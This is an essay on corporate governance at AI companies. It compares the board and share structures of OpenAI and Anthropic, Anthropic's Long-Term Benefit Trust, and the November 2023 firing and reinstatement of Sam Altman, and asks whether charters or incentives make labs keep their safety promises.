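# Boards, Incentives and Trust in AI Companies

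## What a board does, and what it means to trust a company

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who runs a company, who can overrule them and whose interests they must serve. Usually only lawyers and investors care about it, but it has become a public question for the companies that build the most capable AI models. The founders of the two best known, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Both companies have made safety commitments that may cost them money, and both adopted unusual governance structures in the hope that these would help them keep those commitments.

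That hope has been in doubt since November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. One reading is that OpenAI needed a better board. Another is that no board can resist investors and staff who stand to lose a lot of money. The disagreement is about whether an AI company's board design or the incentives of the people around the company make it keep its safety promises.

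### The board and the people around it

A board of directors is the small group of people who hold legal authority over a company. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* puts the business and affairs of every corporation in the state under the direction of its board. The board hires and fires the executives, who run the company from day to day. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its company law, also gives directors the job of setting long-term strategy and checking that managers obey the law. Shareholders own the company, and in most companies they elect the directors. They also vote on some major transactions, but they cannot give the executives orders.

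Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty toward the company or charitable purpose they serve. Care means informing themselves before they decide and critically evaluating what managers tell them. Loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of their own. If a majority of the board had no conflicting interest and acted carefully and in good faith, a judge will let the decision stand even if it turns out badly. Whom or what directors must be loyal to depends on the kind of organization.

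In an ordinary company, directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. They may treat workers generously or recall a dangerous product, but they have to justify doing so by the stockholders' long-term interest. Other groups are "considered only instrumentally", in the words of a Delaware ruling described in Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026). This still leaves a board considerable freedom, since it can nearly always argue that avoiding a disaster is good for stockholders in the long run.

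A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, so they can turn down a profitable opportunity without wronging any owner. In exchange for benefits such as tax exemption, the organization binds itself to a stated mission. The law scholar Kevin Frazier likens this arrangement to a contract with the state in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (2025). OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. But a nonprofit cannot raise money by selling shares, and by 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations would never pay for frontier research, so they set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control.

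A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a second purpose written into its charter. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in the charter. The general PBC rule doesn't rank these interests, so directors may give up some profit for safety or some safety for profit. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI Group, which has run OpenAI's business since October 2025 under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities.

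### Reliability, prediction and trust

Suppose a lab has promised never to release a model that will help a user break into a hospital's network. A week before a launch, an engineer discovers that the model will do this if the request is phrased a certain way. Fixing it will take two months. A rival is about to launch, and nobody outside the company knows about the flaw.

If the flaw is certain to come out on launch day, launching would hurt the company more than delaying, and almost any company would delay. An outsider therefore learns very little from the delay. An outsider learns more when the flaw would probably stay hidden and delaying would hurt the company. In the sense that matters for AI safety, a company's reliability is the extent to which it keeps its commitments when doing so hurts the company and is hard for outsiders to check. Trust is an outsider's willingness to depend on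 the company without being able to check or compel it, and it may not match the company's reliability.

The less an outsider can find out about a company, the more they have to rely on trust. In *Trusting groups* (2023), the philosopher Matthew Bennett imagines a resident who hears that a local factory is polluting the water. The resident can take the company's word, read the figures it files with the regulator, or test the waste water. The rough equivalents for an AI lab are believing its safety pledge, reading the test results it chooses to publish, and sending in independent evaluators. Each step replaces some trust with checking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same point about people, that past some threshold, the more you monitor someone, the less you are trusting them.

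Trust is also different from prediction. Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something more, and they usually point to the fact that we are merely disappointed when an alarm clock breaks but feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise. On Annette Baier's influential account, the additional element is reliance on the other person's goodwill. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that counting on someone to behave selfishly is therefore not trusting them, however confident you are that they will. A lab that repairs flaws only when doing so is profitable is predictable in this way. Someone who knew its finances could predict its behavior fairly well, including its decision to ship the model when the flaw is found a week before the launch.

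Russell Hardin thought self-interest could be enough to make someone trustworthy. On his theory, a trustworthy person takes the other party's interests into account because they want the relationship to continue. A company with a reputation to protect seems to fit this description. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that you can keep a relationship going by serving only those interests whose neglect the other party would notice. Reputation therefore gives an AI lab much less reason to fix a flaw that only one engineer has seen than one that outsiders can see.

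"Trust" may not be the right word for companies. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, Katherine Hawley tentatively argued that we need only reliability from groups, and that resentment over a group's failures should be directed at the individuals who designed, ran or supervised it. Hawley added that reliability comes in degrees and applies to particular tasks, so a lab might be reliable at testing its models but very unreliable at reporting the results. Bennett replied that trusting a group is distinct from simply relying on it, because trust means relying on the group's commitments and its capacity to act on them. A corrupt politician who relies on the courts to be weak, for example, does not trust them.

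For AI companies the practical difference between the two positions is small, but Bennett's two conditions, commitment and capacity, are useful. The engineer who found the flaw may be fully committed to the promise but unable to delay the launch, while the executive who sets the date can delay it but may not be committed to the promise. Much of governance design (the formal rules on who appoints directors, what they owe, what they are told and what they can block) is an attempt to ensure that the same people have both.

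### Why a lab might keep its promise

The governance view holds that such rules largely determine whether a company keeps its promises. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from shareholders on the theory that a shielded board would make safer decisions. In the example, the engineer's finding reaches independent directors, who are not executives and have no tie to the company likely to sway them, and they use their power to stop the launch. The view predicts that, under equal commercial pressure, a lab with an independent and empowered board keeps costly promises more often than a lab without one. If the two kinds of lab break their promises at the same rate, the view is wrong.

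The incentive view predicts that a company's conduct follows its funding needs, share ownership and competition, regardless of its charter. The best-known mechanism comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who call it amoral drift. In their example, a listed company spends money to stay clean, and a bidder who plans to make it dirty and more profitable offers shareholders a premium. Many shareholders would prefer the company to stay clean, but no small holding decides the outcome, so each owner feels little responsibility and sells. Managers who want to keep control anticipate such a bid and make the company dirty themselves. Hart and Zingales add that directors tend to believe the law obliges them to maximize shareholder value, so the drift occurs even without a bidder.

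That story is about companies with thousands of scattered shareholders, which the AI labs did not have in their early years. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* therefore attributes the pressure to what it calls superstakeholders, meaning suppliers, partners or employees who gain from the company's profits and whom it cannot easily replace. If they are unhappy, they can bring the company to a halt, whereas an unhappy small shareholder can only sell. On this account, the labs protected themselves against pressure from shareholders but not from everyone else with a claim on the profits.

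Toner and McCauley came round to the incentive view after serving on OpenAI's board. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* (2024), they recall joining the board cautiously optimistic that its structure could be a model for others. They concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for regulation. Their testimony deserves weight, though they were parties to the dispute and it concerns one company. The incentive view would be weakened if labs with similar funding needs, ownership and rivals behaved differently year after year, and those differences matched differences in their boards.

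A company's conduct may also depend on its leaders' character. Perhaps the lab in the example delays the launch because the person in charge is honest and afraid of the consequences, and would do so under any charter. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter asks whether OpenAI's founders were ever committed to safe development, and finds no easy answer. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) summarizes reporting on memos by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, that amount to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". These are allegations, and both men went on to found rival companies. If character determines conduct, a company's conduct should change when its leaders change, and those leaders should behave similarly at their next company.

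Even when a company has an elaborate governance structure, the character of the people who fill its seats still matters. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Frazier, interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called the choice of those trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

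On a combined view, structure matters because it determines which incentives reach the decision-makers. Hawley describes how organizations can make their members more trustworthy through rewards, penalties and entry requirements, or less so by rewarding loyalty to the group over honesty to outsiders. At OpenAI, many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. If the combined view is right, this separation will affect conduct, apart from any formal power the committee holds. Shielding directors from incentives will still achieve little, however, if staff can undo their decision by leaving.

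This is probably the most plausible of the four positions and also the easiest to abuse. Once a promise has been kept or broken, one can always explain the outcome by saying that a rule blocked some incentive or failed to block it. The position is a real explanation only if its proponents say in advance which pressures a given rule will block.

### Telling the explanations apart

The ideal test of a board's effect would compare two labs that make the same promise under the same pressure but have different boards. Something close to this happened in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements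 but judged that they fell short of the pledge. Even if Anthropic honors its own pledge in full, the contrast would not settle much about the effect of boards, because the two companies also differ in their leaders and finances.

Changes inside a single company hold more of this constant. The explanations disagree about which changes should alter conduct:

| What changes, other things equal | Governance view | Incentive view | Character | Combined view |
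|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charter or the board's powers | Conduct changes | No change | No change | Changes if different pressures now reach the deciders |
| Funding, share ownership or competition | Little change under a strong board | Conduct changes | Little change | Changes if the pressure reaches people who decide or can obstruct |
| The leaders | Little change under a strong board | No change | Conduct changes | Little change if the new leaders face the same pressures |

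Two real events roughly match the first two rows. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring changed the rules while Altman stayed in charge, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought in public investors while its founders kept control of general shareholder votes. Neither is a controlled comparison. The restructuring, for example, changed both what investors could earn and what directors owed. No single comparison removes the selection problem either. Founders choose their own governance, and those who care most about safety may be the ones who choose strong boards, in which case the board would be credited with a good record that was due to the founders.

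The number of launches a board has stopped is also hard to interpret. A board that has never stopped one may be so formidable that managers fix every flaw before it hears of any, or it may be kept uninformed. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) therefore look for evidence that someone has used the power to stop, or tested it under independent observation, because otherwise the authority is "a claim, not a fact". They also ask whether a stop would hold if competitors carried on. They consider the most informative measure to be how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, before a stop was necessary.

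Companies rarely have to publish such numbers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, nonetheless set much the same standard. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". For the lab with the hidden flaw, that would mean a dated record of when the engineer found it, which executives and directors heard about it, and what happened to the launch.

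## Who appoints and removes the directors

In the lab with the hidden flaw, the executive who sets the launch date can overrule the engineer, the board can replace the executive, and somebody can replace the board. Outsiders seldom notice the power to replace the board because its holders can influence directors without using it. Directors have a reason to listen to people they know could remove them.

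In an ordinary company, the shareholders appoint and remove the directors. Control at each level is the power to replace someone. Shareholders cannot reverse a decision they dislike, but they can elect directors who might.

The power to appoint directors does not always bring control of the company. The people who hold it may control too few seats to change a majority of the board, or may control enough seats but leave some empty. Someone else may be able to take the power away before they have finished using it. Directors may disagree with whoever chose them, as the law entitles them to. A chief executive with loyal staff can also survive a valid dismissal, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI in 2023.

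OpenAI and Anthropic both used special classes of stock to keep investors from controlling this chain. Delaware lets a company issue shares that carry votes but no claim on profits, or the reverse. Both companies have a "Class N" stock, but OpenAI's belongs to the nonprofit Foundation and elects the board, while Anthropic's belongs mainly to business partners and has almost no voting rights.

### OpenAI: a single elector

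The OpenAI Foundation controls the board of OpenAI Group through its Class N stock. It owns about 26% of the company, which would not be enough to control the board of an ordinary company. The investors who own the rest do not appoint any directors. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general confirms the Foundation's authority to appoint and remove every director.

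The power to appoint matters more here than the power to remove. Even if other stockholders could also vote a director out, the Foundation would fill the vacancy. They could disrupt the board, and perhaps wear it down with repeated removals, but they could not take it over.

The Foundation's sitting directors choose its new directors. No investor can buy a seat on a board chosen this way, but no outside electorate can correct it either, and a majority that came to share the business's outlook could keep appointing people who agree. Because the two boards overlap, some directors might also have to consider removing themselves in a dispute.

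On paper, a majority of the Foundation's board can decide who runs the business. If that majority wanted a new chief executive and the directors of the business refused, the Foundation could replace those directors with people who agreed. No founder or investor has enough votes to stop it.

### Anthropic: a trust and seven founders

Anthropic divides the same power between two groups. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, after an offering at $83 a share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document in which it described itself to investors, sets out five classes of common stock:

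| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the "Class T" directors, who fill four of seven seats | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
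| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

"General matters" include the election of the three directors whom the trust does not elect. The co-founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1% of that vote, even if the company issues more shares to the public, so they can fill those three seats even if every other stockholder objects.

The co-founders hold the Class F share through Founder LLC, in which each continuing founder has one vote, so four of the seven can decide how to cast it. Financial Express lists their holdings at roughly 240 million Class A shares each, some of them as options. Together that is about an eighth of the company at the offer price, so the founders have far more votes than their stake alone would give them. A founder can lose their place by quitting, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to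 The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). Anthropic justifies this arrangement by saying the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

The trust is supposed to be the counterweight. Its five trustees vote the single Class T share as a unit. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) explains that the trust elects only three of the seven directors by itself. It nominates a fourth, but can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Most summaries of the structure report that the trust's share elects all four, which would give the trust a majority.

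The founders' place on the nominating committee depends on a stock exchange rule. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a company's board candidates, but it exempts a "controlled company", where one holder or group has more than half the votes for electing directors. Anthropic expects to use the exemption for its nominating committee, though not for its audit and pay committees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, will sit on the nominating committee. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* (2026), Anthropic counts as a controlled company because the trust can elect most of its board. If so, the trust's power to elect those directors allows a founder to sit on the committee that can veto some of them.

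### When the trustees want a new chief executive

Suppose the five trustees conclude that Anthropic's chief executive should go, and the founders want him to stay.

The trustees cannot dismiss him. As NDTV Profit points out, their share only lets them elect and remove directors. They can try to persuade the board, but they cannot tell it what to do. Even the directors they elected owe their duties to the company and may honestly think the trustees are wrong.

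The board then votes on whether to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. With all seven directors present, dismissal needs four votes. The founders can elect three of the directors, two of whom are Amodei and his sister Daniela. If all three vote to keep him, the trustees need all four Class T directors to vote for dismissal. The founders' 50.1% does not affect the outcome, because stockholders do not vote on who runs the company.

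Suppose one of the three directors whom the trust alone elects refuses. The trustees can remove that director and elect someone who agrees with them, and the founders have no vote on either decision. The trustees can then ask the board to vote again. This takes time and would be hard to hide, because a listed company has to announce a director's departure within days.

They do have a say over the remaining Class T director. If that person sides with the founders, the motion fails by three votes to four. The trustees then need the nominating committee's consent to make a change, and a committee under the founders' control has no reason to give it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that trustees who disagree with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority".

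An empty seat would not help them either, because a three-to-three vote leaves the chief executive in place. Under the charter in force before the listing, he could break ties except when he had a conflict of interest, as he would here.

Even if the board votes to dismiss the chief executive, he could remain a director, because his seat depends on votes that the founders control. He might also keep his place in Founder LLC, since dismissal without cause is not among the reported grounds for losing it. The founders could also respond by overruling the trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that they can do this if the employees join them.

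OpenAI's staff had no vote on Altman's dismissal in 2023 and reversed it by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, have a formal vote in at least some disputes of this kind, through the Class E stock. Mowshowitz reports that an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which should give more weight to people who have given up some of their own gains. But pledging shares does not make employees impartial between the trustees and a chief executive they chose to work for.

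The trustees can replace the chief executive only if the director they share with the founders agrees, and the change will last only if the employees don't help to undo it. This is a much weaker position than the OpenAI Foundation's. But the founders' power over the board is also limited. They can fill three seats and block a change to a fourth, but they need the trust to nominate anyone new for that seat. A new majority therefore needs both sides' consent, and in a deadlock the incumbent stays.

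### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, including Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, and each serves a one-year term, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust appointed Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve. In October 2026 it added Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* (2026).

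Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Turnover weakens the direct connection between founders and trustees. Two more of the original trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, had left by January 2026, when Anthropic announced the appointment of the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. But a self-electing body can preserve its founders' outlook for a long time, because people tend to choose successors they find sensible.

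The trustees' expertise is a separate worry. They are supposed to bring knowledge of AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Bernanke knows about financial crises, and another trustee, Richard Fontaine, knows about national security. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This matters because the trustees' main job is to judge people, and to judge a director they need some idea of what questions a director should ask an AI company's managers.

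Shareholders can vote out directors, but nobody outside the trust elects the trustees, so it is less clear who holds them to account. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), lawyers who worked on the arrangement explain that the company itself and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough can enforce the trust's terms. These are the parties the trustees may have to resist, and they do not include the public, for whose benefit the trust exists.

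### Is the trust weak?

The best-known criticism of the trust came from Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the conduct of AI companies. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Stein-Perlman pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Without knowing how large a majority this required, outsiders could not tell whether it was a remote emergency measure or something a few large investors could quickly arrange. Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, but did not claim to know that it was powerless.

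Anthropic never hid the stockholders' power to override the trust. It called the trust an experiment, and its lawyers described the override as a failsafe in case the trustees behaved badly or the design proved faulty. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats, on the theory that the design would by then need less revision. A failsafe is reasonable, because five people whom nobody else elects could do a company great damage, and a structure with no means of repair would frighten off investors. But the stockholders would also be the ones judging the trustees' conduct, and they could use the override against good trustees whose decisions had annoyed them.

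Anthropic also had a reason to make the trust sound modest. After OpenAI's board fired Altman, customers and investors asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (2024) reports that he said it could not. His answer was good news for anyone worried about their investment, but less reassuring for anyone who hoped that the trust could remove a chief executive against the company's wishes.

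The charter answered part of Stein-Perlman's question before the listing. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong writer loops (2026) found nothing in the charter that allowed other stockholders to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of other classes. Loops inferred that any means of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026. A separate voting agreement was also unpublished, and loops thought it might bind the trust to appoint directors in particular ways. The charter entitled the trust to advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that its directors could try to stop them.

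The prospectus confirmed the founders' 50.1% and described the employees' stock. Mowshowitz reads it as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Amazon and Google, the large outside investors that particularly worried Stein-Perlman, get Class N stock, which doesn't vote on general matters. They therefore cannot use their shares to outvote the trustees, but they may have other kinds of influence as suppliers of computing power.

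Stein-Perlman was therefore right that the trust can be overruled, but the people who can overrule it are mostly inside the company. The founders and staff are a sensible group to hold that power if the danger is an impatient investor, but a poor one if the danger is that everyone at Anthropic becomes convinced it has to launch before a rival does. Each founder's stake was worth around $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have promised to give 80% of their shares to charity, which reduces their personal gain but not their wish to see the company win.

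The trust has also been slow to fill its seats. In 2024 it elected one director out of five, and figures quoted in the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post had that number rising to two that July and three that November. But the trust did not appoint Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, until May 2025. Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) presented his appointment as part of a continuing effort to build the board. A year later Jay Kreps resigned from another of the trust's seats. By then the board had seven seats, and the trust was entitled to fill four.

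According to loops, Kreps's seat was still empty on October 7, 2026. That left three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom it had not, and the chief executive could break most ties. For more than four months, the trust had a right to a majority of the board but did not have one. Perhaps the trustees were looking for someone who understood AI and had no tie to a competitor, and such people are scarce. The delay is harder to excuse because Anthropic spent those months preparing to go public and redesigning its governance.

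The trust still has some value, because three directors who do not depend on the founders for their seats can ask awkward questions and resign in public if they get no answers. The trust's power is also likely to grow. The Class F share begins to expire once two or fewer of the co-founders or their successors remain, and the employees' Class E stock expires with it. From then on, the founders could no longer outvote everyone else or join with employees to overrule the trust, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company.

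As a further protection, Anthropic plans to have a staggered board once the Class F share is gone, KSL reports. In the usual version, directors serve three-year terms and only a third of them face election each year, so a bidder who bought most of the voting shares would need two annual elections to win a majority of the board. Delaware's default rule also prevents stockholders from removing directors of a staggered board without cause. A bidder for Anthropic would still face the directors elected by the trust, so staggering would matter most if the trust had also lost its special share. Staggering would also protect directors who do their job badly.

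The trust may therefore not reach its greatest formal strength until many years from now, after the founders have left. That could be too late if the dangerous decisions come earlier. Anthropic's founders expect very powerful AI within a few years, and over that period they will have a large say in who sits on the board.

### Founders and parents at other companies

Founder control is common in technology companies, and Anthropic's version is milder than most. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of the company but has about 60% of the votes, because his Class B shares carry ten votes each. He can elect every director on his own, so the chief executive chooses the board that is supposed to supervise him. Directors can advise him or resign, but if they tried to dismiss him, he could replace them.

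SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, is similar. The Straits Times, comparing it with Anthropic, notes that SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026 left power concentrated with its chief executive, Elon Musk. Dario Amodei, by contrast, has one of seven votes over the Class F share, and would need three of his co-founders to agree before using it to protect himself. They have worked together for years and left OpenAI as a group, so they might well agree. But they could also turn against him, and Meta has no such group.

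Founder control at least protects a company from the takeover bids that Hart and Zingales described. Nobody can buy Meta from its scattered shareholders and make it more harmful against Zuckerberg's wishes. But his voting control also protects him from shareholders who want the company to do less harm. For years, activists tried to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Founder control makes a company about as responsible as its founder, as people who believe that character determines conduct would expect.

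Google DeepMind's controlling shareholder is its parent company. DeepMind was an independent London lab until Google bought it in 2014. Its founders then spent years seeking more autonomy, including a separate legal structure with an independent board, arguing that a single corporation should not control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had failed. Google could consult DeepMind's leaders and set up review committees, but it kept the power to replace the people in charge.

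A parent company has little reason to agree to an independent board. It has already paid for the subsidiary, and the board could refuse to let it use what it bought. DeepMind's founders had sold their votes, so their main remaining leverage was the threat to leave. Anthropic created its Class T stock in 2023, at the close of an early funding round and before Amazon had invested. Later investors had no existing control to surrender and could either accept the trust or not invest.

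## November 2023: OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, an interviewer asked Sam Altman why anyone should trust him with the powerful technology OpenAI was building. Altman replied that nobody should have to trust one person with it, and that OpenAI's board could fire him, which he thought was important. The board fired him that November, and he had the job back within five days. California Insider quotes him as later saying on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work".

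The incentive view leans more heavily on those five days than on anything else that has happened at an AI company.

### The five days

The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI began 2023 with nine members. Three left in the following months: Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist; and Will Hurd, a former congressman. Nobody replaced them. Three of the remaining six worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University policy center.

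Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any director by written consent, without a meeting or advance notice. Vacancies had reduced the board from nine members to six, so a majority now took four votes instead of five. This made the dismissal possible, but only if all four directors other than Altman and Brockman agreed.

Around noon on Friday, November 17, Altman joined a video call from a hotel in Las Vegas. Sutskever told him that the board was dismissing him and would announce it shortly. Altman asked how he could help, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which retells Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. In its announcement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid in his communications" with it, but gave no example. The board also removed Brockman as chairman. He quit the company the same day, and three senior researchers followed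 him. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year, got almost no notice.

By Saturday investors were trying to get Altman back. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a tender offer that would have let employees sell their stakes at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The firing put the sale in doubt. Altman planned his return from his house in San Francisco with help from Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, and a communications consultant. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). On Saturday the directors agreed in principle to resign and take Altman back, but a deadline passed without a deal.

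On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's office to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati was by then trying to rehire them. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, after two other technology executives had reportedly turned down offers. It also approached Dario Amodei of Anthropic about a possible merger of the two companies, and he refused. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

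On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Reports gave different totals because people kept signing after the letter became public. The best figure is about 745 of some 770 employees, or 97%. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, also signed and publicly apologized for his part in the firing.

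The two sides reached an agreement on Tuesday night, and Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined as a director. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. The share sale went ahead.

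### What came out later

The directors explained very little at the time. Toner gave a much fuller account in a 2024 podcast interview, The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. According to her, the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

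Two executives had then come to the board with screenshots and accounts of what they called psychological abuse. In the same interview, reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), Toner said all four directors concluded that they could no longer believe what Altman told them. She also described a quarrel over a research paper she had co-written, which compared OpenAI's conduct unfavorably with Anthropic's. By her account, Altman tried to push her off the board by misleading other directors, who were already discussing whether to fire him.

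The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the investigation had found that the old board acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OpenAI's summary, the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Altman rejoined the board, which also added three new directors.

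"Did not mandate" is a peculiar standard, because boards are seldom obliged to fire a chief executive. The usual question is whether they had good reason to. OpenAI released no written report, so outsiders cannot check WilmerHale's view on that. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley complained in 2024 that the company had not shared a report even with its staff. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Altman remembered the incoming directors getting oral briefings on the findings, but that someone involved in the inquiry disputed this. The review could have settled whether the directors were right, but the public has only a few sentences about it from OpenAI, which had rehired Altman.

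The New Yorker also described a dossier that Sutskever and others had compiled for the board, about 70 pages of internal messages, documents and photographs with notes. Sutskever said his own document was 52 pages long, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so the longer figure may include material from other people. He had talked with Murati "for a long time" about removing Altman. Semafor reports that some directors read the documents as proof that they could not trust Altman with a role on which the future of humanity might depend.

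Much of this came up again under oath in the spring of 2026, in Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner described a pattern of behavior that included resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Altman called the firing an "incredible betrayal". When Musk's lawyer asked him about the accusations of dishonesty, he mostly said he was unaware of them or asked to see the specific testimony (Gold and Delouya, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, 2026).

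Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were defending a decision they had made, and Musk's side was using their testimony against a competitor. Murati's evidence is harder to discount. She now runs a rival company, but she worked to bring Altman back in 2023, so she has no stake in proving the directors right.

### The argument that incentives won

People who think the episode vindicates the incentive view usually have something like this in mind:

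1. OpenAI's board had full legal power to dismiss the chief executive.
2. It used that power for the sake of its mission.
3. People with money at stake reversed the decision.
4. So OpenAI's structure did not determine who ran the company, and incentives did.

Toner and McCauley themselves were more cautious, saying only that self-governance was not *reliable*. BGR reports that they still stood by the firing, so on their account the board had used its powers properly, even though the firing was reversed.

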